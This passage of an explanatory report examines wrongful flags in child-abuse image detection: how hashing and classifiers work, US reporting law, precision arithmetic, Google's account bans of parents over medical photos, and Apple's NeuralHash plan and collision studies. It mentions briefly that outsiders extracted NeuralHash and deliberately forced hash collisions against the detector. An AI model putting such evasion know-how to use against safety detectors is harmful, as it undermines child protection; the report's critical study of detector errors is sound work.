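# Wrongful flags in child-abuse image detection and their lessons for AI safety classifiers

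## How do services find abuse images, and what is a wrongful flag?

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or video of the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. Email providers, cloud storage companies and social networks run software that checks uploads for it. In the United States, companies report what they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private nonprofit that passes the reports to police. A flag is a detector's signal that a file or an account may break a rule or a law. A flag is wrongful when it leads to a penalty or an accusation against an innocent person, whether the software, a reviewer or the later handling of the case was at fault.

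AI companies now use similar detectors to decide which requests their strongest models answer and which accounts stay open. Scanning for abuse images is much older, and court records, audits and named cases show how such detectors flag innocent people by mistake and what happens to those people afterwards.

### One photo, from upload to police

Suppose a phone backs up a photo to a cloud account. Services differ in which checks they run and in what order, but the simplest compares the photo with pictures that someone has already identified as CSAM. To do this, the service needs only those pictures' hashes, which are short codes that software computes from a file.

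With an exact hash, changing a single pixel produces an entirely different code. Two files with the same code are therefore almost certainly identical, and *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, treats the error rate of exact matching as negligible.

*United States v. Brillhart* (2026), a criminal appeal in the Eleventh Circuit, describes how Google uses exact hashes. Google stores the hashes of files that its trained reviewers have judged to be CSAM. When a user report or an automated scan turns up a suspicious file, Google compares that file's hash with the stored ones. If it finds a match, it sends the file to NCMEC with the hash and a category label. If it finds none, an employee opens the file, decides whether it is CSAM, and may add its hash to the collection. A report based on a match therefore relies on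 an earlier judgement by someone who saw the same picture in another person's account and knew nothing about the present account holder.

Pictures often change slightly when apps resize or compress them, and an exact hash then no longer matches. Perceptual hashes deal with this by giving near-identical pictures the same or similar codes. The best known is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009. In Microsoft's outline, the software turns the picture grey, divides it into a grid and gives each small square a number, and these numbers make up the hash. Ofcom gives a simplified example with a five-by-five grid, where each square brighter than the average gets a 1 and each darker one a 0, producing a 25-digit hash. The software then measures the distance between two hashes and counts them as a match if it is below a set threshold. Each service can choose its threshold.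 A looser one catches more altered copies of abuse images but also matches more unrelated pictures.

A code like this records patterns of light and dark, not what the picture shows. Ofcom gives the example that two very similar photos of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photos of the same hamburger should not. PhotoDNA cannot identify a person or an object in an image, according to Microsoft, so it cannot estimate anyone's age. Now and then, two pictures that look nothing alike to a human get the same perceptual hash, which engineers call a hash collision.

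Both kinds of hash need a list to be compared against. NCMEC maintains one, which it says companies use voluntarily, and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and Interpol maintain others. There is no common standard for adding a picture to a list. For *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026) interviewed 14 experts from seven organisations and compared how five of the organisations run their hash databases. One adds a picture only after three reviewers, who can't see each other's votes, have put it in the same illegal category. Another went from three reviewers to two because an internal evaluation found that the third added little. Yet another varies the number of reviewers with the difficulty of the picture.

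Hash lists don't contain newly taken photos, so services look for new material with classifiers, which are models trained on examples to estimate whether an image belongs to a category. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers who build on the company's models, recommends both hash matching and classifiers. One of the classifiers it lists is Google's Content Safety API, which assigns each file a priority for human review. A higher priority means the file is more likely to be CSAM. Unlike a hash, a classifier can respond to what a picture shows, but it relies only on resemblance to its training examples, and no person has judged the new picture before. Neither hash matching nor a classifier can take into account why someone took a picture, because that information is not in the pixels.

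Companies differ on whether a person then reviews the flagged file. Google says its staff review all newly identified CSAM before the company acts on it, but that statement does not cover copies of known files. In the Brillhart case, human reviewers confirmed three of the four files Google reported, and Google reported the fourth on a hash match alone. Yahoo, which reported the same man independently, had a person confirm every file. In *Lawshe v. Verizon Communications Inc* (Middle District of Florida, 2025 order), a customer alleged that nobody at Verizon or its storage contractor Synchronoss looked at the flagged files.

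Google may then warn the user, restrict some services or disable the account. It may first examine other content and account data to decide which. A user who loses an account gets a notice and can appeal. Google reviews up to two appeals and closes any that follow.

The report goes to NCMEC's CyberTipline. NCMEC reviews it and makes it available to police. According to the case note *CA11*, police in the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits can open a reported file without a warrant even if no one at the company has viewed that copy, but police in the Second, Fourth and Ninth need one. In the Brillhart case, a Fort Myers officer opened all the files without a warrant and confirmed what they were. Federal agents then relied on her conclusions to get warrants for the man's apartment, car and accounts. His conviction stood on appeal.

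### What US law requires

The reporting duty is in section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code. Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers* gives the text current through Public Law 119-99 and dates the latest amendment to December 18, 2025. That small amendment requires NCMEC to pass on any supplemental data along with each report.

A provider must report "as soon as reasonably possible" once it has actual knowledge of facts that point to an apparent violation of the federal laws on child pornography, child sex trafficking or the enticement of minors. Subsection (f) of the statute, which PolicyRisk's *Reporting Requirements of Providers* reproduces in full, states that the section does not require providers to monitor users or to "search, screen, or scan" for such material. Under this statute, companies therefore choose whether to scan.

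A provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first offence if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $1 million for later offences. For smaller providers, the limits are $600,000 and $850,000. The *REPORT Act* (2024) raised the fines to these levels. Before then, the limit for a first offence was $150,000.

Providers largely decide what a report contains. They may include the user's identity and location, the image, and the whole conversation around it, or leave any of these out. Police can therefore receive a report about an innocent photo without the messages that would explain it.

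The statute requires companies to report an "apparent violation", but the Florida court in the Lawshe case noted that Congress never defined the term, and that "apparent" can ordinarily mean either plainly so or seemingly so. A company that must report whatever seems to be CSAM will report much more than one that must report only what plainly is. The definition also affects who can sue, because federal law shields providers from most lawsuits over their reports, but the court held that this shield covers only the reports that the section requires, not optional ones. The law firm Perkins Coie concludes that a provider that reports an "unconfirmed" match without checking it can face liability for wrongful disclosure if the picture turns out to be legal. Another firm, ZwillGen, points to a footnote in which the Fourth Circuit interpreted the reporting duty broadly, which favours companies that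 report in doubtful cases. While the question remains unsettled, a company in doubt has good reason to report, because it risks a large fine if it doesn't and a possible lawsuit from one customer if it does.

### Measuring a detector's errors

A false positive is a flag on content that is not what the detector is supposed to find. The table shows the four possible outcomes for an invented detector that scans 1,000,100 photos, of which 100 are CSAM.

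| | CSAM | Not CSAM |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 (correct flags) | 1,000 (false positives) |
| **Not flagged** | 10 (misses) | 999,000 (correctly left alone) |

The base rate is the share of all photos that are CSAM, here about one in 10,000. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent photos that the detector flags, here 1,000 out of a million, or 0.1%. Precision is the share of flagged photos that are CSAM, here 90 out of 1,090, or about 8%.

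The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse. This detector wrongly flags only one innocent photo in a thousand, yet eleven of every twelve flags are wrong because there are so many more innocent photos than CSAM. Precision also depends on how common CSAM is. If 1,000 of the photos were CSAM instead of 100, the same software would produce 900 correct flags and the same 1,000 false ones, raising precision to 47%. Someone who has just lost an account wants to know the precision, which can't be calculated from the false-positive rate without the base rate and the share of real CSAM that the detector catches.

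A false positive alone is not a wrongful flag, because a reviewer may dismiss it and the account holder may never hear of it. A wrongful flag can also start with software that worked as designed.

### Four causes of a wrongful flag

- A false match: the software links an innocent picture to a listed one, or to the category, by mistake.
- Missed context: the software or the reviewer reads the picture correctly but does not know the circumstances that make it innocent, as with the photos that parents took for a doctor and Google flagged.
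- A wrong entry in the reference list: the match is accurate, but the listed picture never belonged there.
- A fault in the process after the flag: nobody checks, or a reviewer or a report gets the facts wrong.

Wrong entries seem to be rare on the one list that outsiders have checked in full. NCMEC chose Concentrix (2024), a company with a large content-moderation business, to carry out two independent reviews of each of the 538,922 images and videos on its list. NCMEC says Concentrix did the work for free. The moderators objected to 59 files, or about one in 9,100. Fifty did not meet the federal definition of child pornography, five were cartoons, two would not play, and in two the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child or an adult. NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days.

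That result is reassuring about the list, but it does not estimate how many people a bad entry affects. A widely shared legal picture listed by mistake could match in a great many accounts. Rottier and colleagues note that hashes spread from one provider to the next, so a single mistaken entry can cause errors at services far removed from the one that added it. Most outsiders cannot repeat the check because, as Ofcom notes, possessing the underlying pictures may itself be illegal.

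For some entries, it is unclear what "wrong" would mean. Dutch police reviewers told Rottier and colleagues that they class certain pictures as CSAM because they recognise the series the pictures come from. One said of such a picture, "On its own, this image is not punishable." Dutch case law allows this classification if at least one item in the series shows explicit abuse. The neutral picture would still produce a match for a person who has only that picture and doesn't know where it came from. The researchers also had three police reviewers classify the same files. On 8.4% of the files, at least one reviewer disagreed with the others, even though the later reviewers could see the earlier votes. This suggests how hard the judgement can be for people who make it every day, but it is not an error rate for any list, because the sample was not random and files without consistent votes stay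 out of the databases.

Causes can also combine, as in William Lawshe's case against Verizon and Synchronoss. Lawshe kept legal pornography featuring adult models in his Verizon cloud storage. Two of the pictures matched list entries, one tagged "apparent" CSAM and the other "unconfirmed". Synchronoss reported the first in October 2022 and the second in January 2023. In the second report, Synchronoss stated that it "had viewed the entire contents" of the file and that the file showed a prepubescent child. Lawshe alleges that no one had looked at it, and that even a glance would have shown adults. NCMEC passed both reports on, and the second led to his arrest. The court had to accept his account as true at this stage of the lawsuit, and the companies may still disprove it.

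If his account is right, the matching software made no mistake. The pictures in his storage were almost certainly the ones on the list, and a company that graded its detector on accurate matches would count both as successes. The error was in the list, which included two legal pictures, one of them tagged as unconfirmed. The second report made things worse by indicating to police that a person had already done the checking.

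## What happened to parents whose medical photos Google flagged?

In August 2022, Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported on two fathers in different cities who had photographed their young sons' genital infections for a doctor. Google's software flagged the photos and its staff upheld the flags. Google closed both men's accounts, and police investigated them. The police cleared both men, but Google kept their accounts closed.

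### Mark, San Francisco

Hill identified the first father only as Mark. He was a stay-at-home parent in his forties and a former software engineer. In February 2021, he noticed that his toddler's groin was swollen and sore and took photos on his Android phone to document it. Because of the pandemic, his wife arranged a video consultation for the next morning. The nurse who scheduled it asked for photos in advance, according to Gizmodo's *Google Flagged Parents’ Photos of Sick Children as Sexual Abuse*. Mark's wife texted them from his phone to hers and uploaded them to the clinic's messaging system. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered.

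Mark's phone had also backed the photos up to Google's cloud automatically, and Google's software flagged them. TechSpot's *Google refuses to reinstate account after it flagged medical images* attributes the flag to both an AI tool and PhotoDNA. It almost certainly came from Google's AI classifier, because PhotoDNA looks for copies of known abuse images and these photos were new. A human moderator then judged that the photos broke Google's rules.

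Two days after Mark took the photos, Google disabled his account. According to The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father*, the notice on his phone mentioned "harmful content" that "might be illegal". It linked to a list of possible reasons, including child sexual abuse, and Mark guessed that his photos had been flagged. He had once worked on similar detection tools and assumed a human moderator would correct the mistake. He asked Google for a review and explained his son's condition, but Google refused.

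Google had also reported him to NCMEC without telling him. Google employees then looked through his whole collection of family photos, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that campaigns against this kind of scanning. Google flagged a video from the account as well.

Within about a week of the photos, San Francisco police obtained search warrants for Google and for Mark's internet provider. The Google warrant covered everything in his account, including his messages, photos, searches and location data. Mark learned of the search only in December 2021, when the police wrote to him. By then the case was closed, and the investigator, Nicholas Hillard, had concluded that Mark had committed no crime. Headlines about a ten-month investigation are misleading, since ten months is how long Mark went without knowing about it.

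Mark appealed to Google again, this time with the police report. Google refused again and, after two months' notice, permanently deleted the account. He consulted a lawyer about suing but decided that it "was probably not worth $7,000".

He lost more than a decade of emails, contact details for friends and former colleagues, and pictures of his son's first years. He also lost his phone number, because Google shut off his Google Fi mobile service. He then couldn't sign in to other websites that sent security codes to that number or to his Gmail address.

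### The father in Houston

In the very similar Texas case, a paediatrician asked a Houston father, whom EFF calls Cassio, for photos of his son to diagnose an infection. Cassio's phone backed them up to Google Photos, and he sent them to his wife through Google's messaging service. Google disabled his account while the couple were buying a house, and losing his email address complicated the purchase. Houston police cleared him too, but Google did not give the account back.

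Google flagged the two men within a day of each other. EFF suggests this may be a coincidence or a sign of a fault in the software or human review at that time, but two cases are too few to tell. Google's later explanation relied partly on the video in Mark's account, but no report of the Houston case mentions a second suspicious item. The medical photos alone seem to have been enough for a permanent ban in that case.

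Neither father ever got his account back, Hill later told Pixel Envy (*From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*). One of them recovered some of his data from the material Google had turned over to the police.

### Google's defence

Google did not concede a mistake in either case. Its spokesperson, Christa Muldoon, said that the company follows US law in defining CSAM and finds it with a combination of hash matching and AI. According to the Guardian report reproduced in Muffett (2022), *Google refuses to reinstate man’s account after he took medical images*, she said that medical experts had trained the reviewers to look for rashes and other problems, but that the reviewers were not medical experts themselves and did not consult one on each case. Google told Gizmodo that its team "consults with pediatricians" to recognise users who may be seeking medical advice. The two statements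 are compatible if the paediatricians help with training and never see the individual photos.

Claire Lilley, Google's head of child safety operations, said the reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photos. She said they had also found a video from six months earlier that showed a child lying in bed with an unclothed woman.

The first point is weak because Mark had photographed a swelling, which need not come with a rash or redness. Parents send photos to a doctor because they can't judge the problem themselves, and a reviewer with some medical training may not be able to either. So a reviewer who sees nothing wrong with the child has learned little about why someone took the picture.

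The video is harder to assess because Mark could not remember it and could no longer open the account to check. He supposed he had filmed his wife and son in bed one morning. If so, it was a second innocent family recording, and it made the first look worse. Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union, told the Guardian that reviewers can get the proper context for a case only through further access to the user's data. Google had that access in Mark's case, and what it found counted against him. The police also had a warrant for the account's videos and found no crime.

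A better argument for Google's caution is that paedophiles also collect and share pictures that parents took innocently. Dave Willner, a Stanford fellow who has worked in trust and safety at several large technology companies, made this point to The New York Times for a November 2023 report, which the NZ Herald republished. A guilty user can also claim a medical reason, and a reviewer with only the picture can't tell that user from an innocent parent. This partly excuses Google's first refusal, when it had only Mark's word. It excuses the second much less, because by then an investigator with access to the whole account had done the checking that Google's reviewers could not.

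Google could point out that the police had to decide whether Mark had committed a crime, while its reviewers had to decide whether a picture met a definition. A picture might meet that definition even if the person who took it had done nothing criminal. That would be a reason to remove the picture, but it does not explain why its owner should lose his email and phone number.

Two months after Hill's report, Susan Jasper, Google's vice president for trust and safety operations, explained the company's standards more fully in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* (2022). She wrote that Google's systems recognise harmless pictures, such as a child playing in the bath, and do not flag them. The staff who check newly detected images have backgrounds in fields such as law, social work and cyber investigations. In the first half of 2022, Google made more than a million reports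 to NCMEC and suspended about 270,000 accounts.

Jasper called the false-positive rate "extremely low" but gave no figure. She also wrote that about 90% of the images Google reports match previously identified CSAM. The fathers' photos were in the other 10%, where the software and the reviewers have no earlier judgement to rely on. A low error rate across all reports could hide a much higher one in this group. As a hypothetical example, if 1% of all reported images were innocent and every match to a known picture was correct, one in ten of the newly detected images would be innocent.

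Jasper promised that Google would give more detailed reasons for suspensions and let people who appeal submit more context, including documents from independent professionals or the police. Accepting such documents would help someone with a doctor's letter, but Mark had already sent Google a police report, and it had made no difference.

### Later cases

In September 2023, a seven-year-old boy in New South Wales, Australia, filmed his own bottom because a classmate had dared him to. He uploaded the video to YouTube from a tablet signed in to the Google account of his mother, Jennifer Watkins. Within minutes, Google's software flagged it as possible child sexual exploitation. An employee confirmed the flag, and Google reported the video to NCMEC. Watkins lost her email, documents and photos, including her work schedule and bank statements.

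She appealed repeatedly and explained that her sons had uploaded the video, but Google rejected her appeals. Because she had a paid account, she could also write to customer service. Agents there told her that the video broke the rules even if it was a child's oblivious act. After more than a month, she contacted The New York Times. Google restored the account a day after a reporter asked about it and acknowledged that the video "was not uploaded maliciously".

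The reviewers missed context in Watkins's case too, but not by misjudging why a picture was taken, as they had with Mark. They had the right explanation from the start, but the agents applied the rules without allowing for it. Google's eventual statement contained nothing that Watkins had not already written in her appeal.

By then, Jasper's first promise had been at least partly kept, since Google had told Watkins that child exploitation was the reason for the ban. She concluded that parents should give their children separate accounts, which Google also encourages. This limits the damage because a ban on a child's account does not spread to the parent's, although a parent's ban does affect the children's accounts, as Google explains in Android Authority's *Google questions family's X-rated Gemini account-ban story* (2026).

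Mark Russo's 2025 case differs from the others because Google's software correctly identified abuse images. Russo, an independent app developer, was building a tool to detect explicit images on a user's own device. To test it, he unpacked NudeNet, a public research dataset of more than 700,000 images, into his Google Drive. He believed it contained only images of adults. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that on July 31 he lost the Gmail account he had held for 14 years, along with the Google services that ran his apps and earned him advertising money. He appealed the same day and told Google where the images came from, but Google rejected that appeal and a second one.

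Russo also alerted NCMEC and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, which investigated. In *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, the charity reports finding nearly 680 images that it knows or suspects to be abusive or harmful material involving minors, about one in a thousand of the images in the collection. More than 120 of them show identified or known victims. The collection had been available for download since June 2019. Russo's tip led the charity to have the images taken down.

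Google reinstated Russo only after 404 Media asked for comment. Its spokesperson said that CSAM had been in the account but that "the review should have determined that the user's upload was non-malicious". By Google's account, the error was in the review that followed the flag. Better image recognition would not have prevented this ban, and might have found more of the illegal images in his account.

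A mother in Colorado waited four months for her account, which Google restored after The New York Times raised her case. Pixel Envy notes that, under the deletion practice Google describes, her data should have been deleted long before then. Hers is one of three cases in which Google reversed itself after a journalist got in touch. Publicity doesn't always work, though. The Times also took up the two fathers' cases, and neither got his account back. Journalists tend to write about people whose appeals have failed, so these cases don't show how often ordinary appeals succeed, but they do show that a failed appeal is weak evidence of guilt.

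### Would Google's current rules have helped Mark?

Google has changed its policy on disabled accounts since Mark's ban. According to the policy's change log, in August 2021, six months after the ban, Google added the list of violations that can prevent users from downloading their data. It added the limit of two appeals in June 2023. The second appeal may include new information.

In the current version of *Your account is disabled*, Google warns that users may be unable to download their data after "egregious" violations, including child sexual abuse and exploitation. Google may delete an account if its owner does not win an appeal. EU residents and citizens may have further options, but these would not have helped a man in San Francisco unless he was an EU citizen.

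| What Mark lost | Google's current rule | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to email and other services | Google may warn a user or restrict some services instead of disabling the account | Yes, if Google had chosen a lighter penalty |
| His phone number, and the security codes sent to it | The help pages give no exception for phone service | Only if a lighter penalty had spared Google Fi |
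| Copies of emails, contacts and family photos | A download may be unavailable after a child-safety ban | Probably not |
| The account itself, after police cleared him | A second appeal may include new information | Only if the reviewer had accepted the police report |
| His privacy during the police search | An appeal concerns the account, not the report to NCMEC | No |

A lighter penalty could have made the biggest difference, since most of the harm came from losing every service at once. But Google chooses the penalty, which it says depends on the nature and severity of the violation, and its reviewers believed they had found CSAM in Mark's account. Watkins and Russo also lost every Google service, although an innocent explanation was available in both cases.

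*A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) describes a ban in November 2026 that had nothing to do with child safety. Google's anti-hijacking software disabled a developer's account by mistake. His complaint reached millions of people, and he had the account back within a day. Google then promised to let more people recover suspended accounts with a code sent by text message. This is a sensible way to check that the right person is signing in, but it would not help a parent accused over a photo. Mark could not have received the code anyway, because his phone number had stopped working.

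An appeal can't restore data that has already been deleted, and at least one user has gone to court to prevent deletion. Neel Shukla, a computer engineer in India, says that Google blocked his account in April 2023 because he had uploaded a childhood photo of his grandmother bathing him. NDTV reports that he was two years old in the picture. If he is right about the cause, the software flagged the kind of bath picture that Jasper said it would not flag. In 2024 the Gujarat High Court temporarily barred Google from deleting his data, according to Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court temporarily restrains Google from deleting data in man's account*.

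The limit of two appeals could even have left Mark worse off. He used his first within days of the ban, and the police letter arrived ten months later. If he had used his second while he waited, as Russo did before Google's reversal, the current rules would have let Google close his next appeal without reading the police report. To save his second appeal for the report, he would have had to wait ten months without knowing that the police were investigating him.

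## Why can an innocent image match a known abuse image?

Google's classifier flagged the fathers' photos because of what they showed. Perceptual hashing can instead match an innocent picture to a listed abuse image that looks nothing like it. This almost never happens in tests on general photo collections, but it happened hundreds of times more often in a 2026 test on faces.

### Why tolerance brings collisions

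To recognise altered copies of a picture, perceptual hashing has to ignore most of the fine detail that distinguishes one picture from another. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) illustrates this with a colour photo and a black-and-white copy that have the same hash. Two unrelated pictures can also be alike in the little detail that remains, so their hashes can match. *Perceptual versus cryptographic hashes for CSAM scanning*, a post by the security engineer Eric Rescorla on Educated Guesswork, describes the greater risk of such collisions as a tradeoff for catching altered copies.

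Collisions, where different pictures share a code, must also exist because there are far more possible pictures than codes. NeuralHash, Apple's perceptual hash, produces a code of 96 ones and zeros, which allows 2⁹⁶ codes, or about 8 × 10²⁸.

People photograph the same kinds of things in the same ways, and software that gives similar pictures similar codes will crowd them into a small part of the available range. This makes two different pictures more likely to share a code than if pictures were spread evenly across all the codes. With an even spread, someone would have to hash about 2⁴⁸ pictures, or 280 trillion, before expecting to find such a pair.

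No setting prevents every false match. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a critique by 14 computer scientists of scanning on phones, points out that perceptual hashes and classifiers both have false-positive rates above zero. It matters how high those rates are and which pictures the systems wrongly flag.

### Apple's plan of 2021

In August 2021, Apple announced that it would check photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, its cloud storage service, against hashes of known CSAM. Apple never launched the system, but it published error rates and design choices that other companies keep private.

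Before uploading a photo, the phone would compute its NeuralHash and compare it with an encrypted list of hashes, each submitted by at least two child-safety organisations under different governments. Encryption would hide the result of each comparison from the phone, and from Apple until the account passed a threshold of 30 matches. Apple's servers could then open low-resolution versions of only the matching photos.

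The servers would next run a second, independent perceptual hash on those photos. Apple meant this check mainly to catch pictures that someone had deliberately altered to cause a false match. It would also catch accidental collisions, unless both hashes failed on the same pictures. Rescorla writes in Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* that the second hash had to stay secret to be useful against deliberate attacks. If the second hash confirmed the matches, an Apple employee would look at the photos, and only then could Apple disable the account and report it to NCMEC. The user could appeal.

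In a security review of the plan, Apple (2021) reported comparing 100 million photos that were not CSAM with hashes from NCMEC's collection and getting three false matches. A separate test on about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults produced none. To set the threshold, Apple assumed a higher rate of one false match per million photos as a worst case, and a photo library larger than any actual customer's. It then chose a threshold to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. Apple called the assumed rate "two orders of magnitude" more cautious than the measured rate of three in 100 million, but the factor is about 33.

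In *Apple's CSAM detection technology*, David Forsyth (2021), a computer-vision professor at the University of Illinois, found Apple's design convincing. He stressed that one false match would not trigger an alert and judged it highly unlikely that harmless users would suffer. He based this on material Apple had shown him, and Apple published his assessment.

Sarah Jamie Lewis, a privacy researcher, objected in Open Privacy's *Revisiting First Impressions* that nobody outside Apple knew what the 100 million photos showed or how many hashes the list contained. Both affect the result, because a longer list gives each photo more chances to match something, and a hash that works well on landscapes may work less well on people.

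The test on adult pornography used pictures closer to the relevant kind, but it was too small to confirm Apple's assumed worst case of one error per million. Finding no errors in 500,000 tries is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about six per million.

Within two weeks of the announcement, a developer had extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's operating system, and another person had deliberately produced two different pictures with the same hash. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* reports that Apple called this a generic version, not the final one, and pointed to the second check on its servers. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too. Nicholas Weaver, another researcher, thought attackers could do little more than annoy Apple's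 reviewers with junk pictures.

Apple cancelled the plan in December 2022, so the one-in-a-trillion figure was never tested on real accounts. The main objections had concerned surveillance, not accidental matches. Abelson and colleagues, for example, warned that governments would press for the scanning to cover other material. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* page now describes nudity warnings for children and does not mention the iCloud plan.

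### Two collisions in ImageNet

The extracted software let outsiders run their own tests. Brad Dwyer, a co-founder of the computer-vision company Roboflow, tried it on ImageNet, a public collection of photos that researchers use to train image-recognition software. Roboflow (2021) reports that he hashed 1,431,168 images and searched for pairs with the same code.

He found 8,272 exact duplicates and 595 other matches. In nearly all of the 595, the two pictures differed only in size, compression, a watermark or something similar, so the software was meant to match them. Two pairs were real collisions. A picture of a nail had the same hash as one of a ski, and a picture of a hatchet had the same hash as one of a nematode, a kind of worm. All four objects lay on plain backgrounds, so there was little else in the pictures to tell them apart.

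To compare this with Apple's result, one has to count pairs of images:

- The collection contains 1,431,168 × 1,431,167 ÷ 2 pairs, or about 1.02 trillion. (Dwyer gives 2 trillion, which counts each pair twice.)
- Two collisions in 1.02 trillion pairs is about one false match per 510 billion comparisons.
- A service compares each new photo with every entry on its list. With 20,000 entries, 100 million photos require 2 trillion comparisons, which would produce about four false matches.

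Four per 100 million photos is very close to Apple's three per 100 million. But the agreement depends on a list length of 20,000, which Dwyer used for illustration because he did not know the actual length. At the same rate per comparison, a longer list would produce proportionally more false matches.

| Entries on the list | Expected false matches per 100 million photos |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 4 |
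| 100,000 | 20 |
| 500,000 | 98 |

The last row gives about one false match per million photos, the rate Apple assumed as its worst case. NCMEC's list was slightly longer than the list in that row when Concentrix checked it. If Apple tested against a list of similar size in 2021, NeuralHash produced about 30 times fewer false matches in Apple's test than the ImageNet rate would predict. If Apple's list was much shorter, the two tests agree. The ImageNet rate is based on only two collisions, so it could be several times too high or too low. Dwyer thought NeuralHash had performed better than he expected, which seems fair for this kind of picture.

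### What a match threshold buys

Suppose an innocent person stores 100,000 photos and the software wrongly matches one photo in a million. On average, such an account would have 100,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.1, false matches. If a single match triggered a flag, the software would wrongly flag about one in ten such accounts.

Requiring several matches makes a wrongful flag much less likely. If the errors are independent, meaning that one false match makes another no more likely, the chance of exactly *k* false matches is close to 0.1ᵏ × e^(−0.1) ÷ *k*!. Adding up these chances for each threshold gives the following results.

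| Matches required | Chance that this innocent account reaches the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 10 |
| 2 | about 1 in 200 |
| 3 | about 1 in 6,500 |
| 5 | about 1 in 13 million |
| 30 | less than 1 in 10⁶² |

So 30 accidental matches are practically impossible for this person. Apple's promise of one in a trillion was much weaker than the figure in the last row because it had to cover the largest library a user might have. With a threshold of 30 matches and an error rate of one in a million per photo, that promise implies that Apple allowed for a library of about six million photos.

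Apple would have learned nothing about someone with 20 known abuse images in iCloud, because 20 was below the threshold. Apple accepted this and described its target as collections of CSAM. A service that wants to act on a single image can't use such a threshold, so it needs a more accurate match or a person to check the match.

A uniform threshold also leaves innocent people who store more photos more exposed than others. Lewis, in *Obfuscated Apples*, compared an average user who stores three or four photos a day with a new parent who takes 50. The parent has about 14 times as many photos, so should expect about 14 times as many false matches. Lewis wrote before Apple published its error rate and used a much higher guess, so her estimates of how often matches would occur are out of date. At Apple's worst-case error rate, the parent would expect one false match in about 55 years.

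The calculation is weaker where it assumes that false matches are independent. People take several shots of the same scene, and a perceptual hash is supposed to give near-identical shots the same code. If one of them falsely matches a list entry, the others probably will too.

An extreme example shows how much the assumption of independence could matter. Suppose the 100,000 photos consist of 2,000 scenes with 50 nearly identical shots each, and the software gives all the shots of a scene the same hash. The expected number of false matches is still 0.1, but one scene matching by chance now produces 50 of them, enough to pass the threshold. The chance that this happens for at least one of the 2,000 scenes is about 1 in 500, compared with 1 in 10⁶² if the photos matched independently. Nobody's library is quite like this, and real software would give some of the shots different hashes.

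Apple's designers knew of a simpler version of the problem. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes the encryption protocol, which gave each photo its own identifier and counted identifiers towards the threshold, so two photos with the same hash could count as two matches. Open Privacy's *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI (ftPSI-AD)* notes that nothing in the protocol prevented this, and that Apple left duplicates for other parts of the system to handle. Software can easily remove exact duplicates, but it can't discard 30 slightly different photos of a birthday cake, because the owner may want all of them. One remedy would be to count how many different list entries an account matches, so the cake photos would count once.

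Apple's reviewers and second hash were meant to stop such an account from being reported. But the one-in-a-trillion figure described the threshold alone, and Apple's published explanation did not mention similar photos.

### Faces collide far more often

ImageNet contains many pictures of objects and animals, whereas family photo libraries, and probably collections of abuse images, are full of faces. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel of KU Leuven tested whether this difference matters by running NeuralHash on 202,599 photos without people and the same number of celebrity portraits (*Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, USENIX Security 2026). They did not alter any picture to force a match. They inspected the matches by eye and decided unclear cases in the software's favour.

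The portraits produced 12 collisions, meaning pairs of different pictures with the same hash, and the photos without people produced none. Each set contains about 20.5 billion pairs, so at the ImageNet rate we would expect 0.04 collisions per set. Finding none among the photos without people is therefore unsurprising, but 12 among the portraits is about 300 times the expected number. That factor is rough because it is based on 14 collisions across the two studies.

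Strongly blurring the portraits raised the number of collisions from 12 to 270. The researchers included blur because people who share abuse images may use it to hide a perpetrator's face. Apple replaced NeuralHash on its Mac computers around the end of 2023 without explaining why. The new version also produced 12 collisions on the unblurred portraits, and more than 1,000 with strong blur.

This happens because portraits use only a small part of the range of possible codes. For photos without people, each of the 96 digits was a one about half the time, as it should be. For portraits, 30 of the digits leaned clearly towards one or zero, and many were correlated, so knowing one digit helped to predict another. The researchers estimate that NeuralHash distinguishes faces about as well as an ideal 31-digit code would, which means there are roughly two billion effective codes instead of 8 × 10²⁸.

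The study estimates that in a set of 100 million portraits, 5.5% would share a NeuralHash with a different portrait. That figure overstates the share of innocent photos that would match a CSAM list, because each portrait in the estimate has 100 million others to collide with. Against a list of half a million portraits, the measured rate implies about 290 false matches per million photos, or 0.03%, which is still 290 times Apple's worst case.

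At that rate, someone with 100,000 portraits would expect about 29 false matches. The threshold of 30 made a wrongful flag practically impossible in the earlier calculation, but here it would offer little protection, even if every error were independent.

Real photo libraries would produce fewer false matches than the portrait test. The test portraits are mostly frontal shots with little background, and more than 70% show white people, so they resemble one another more than family photos do. A CSAM list does not consist of portraits either. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations with access to CSAM to help run a test on real material, but none had agreed when they submitted the paper. The true false-match rate for family photos probably lies in the wide range between the ImageNet rate and the portrait rate.

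Apple's response supports the findings. The researchers say the company reproduced all of their NeuralHash results, acknowledged the problems and was looking for solutions.

### PhotoDNA and the one-in-50-billion claim

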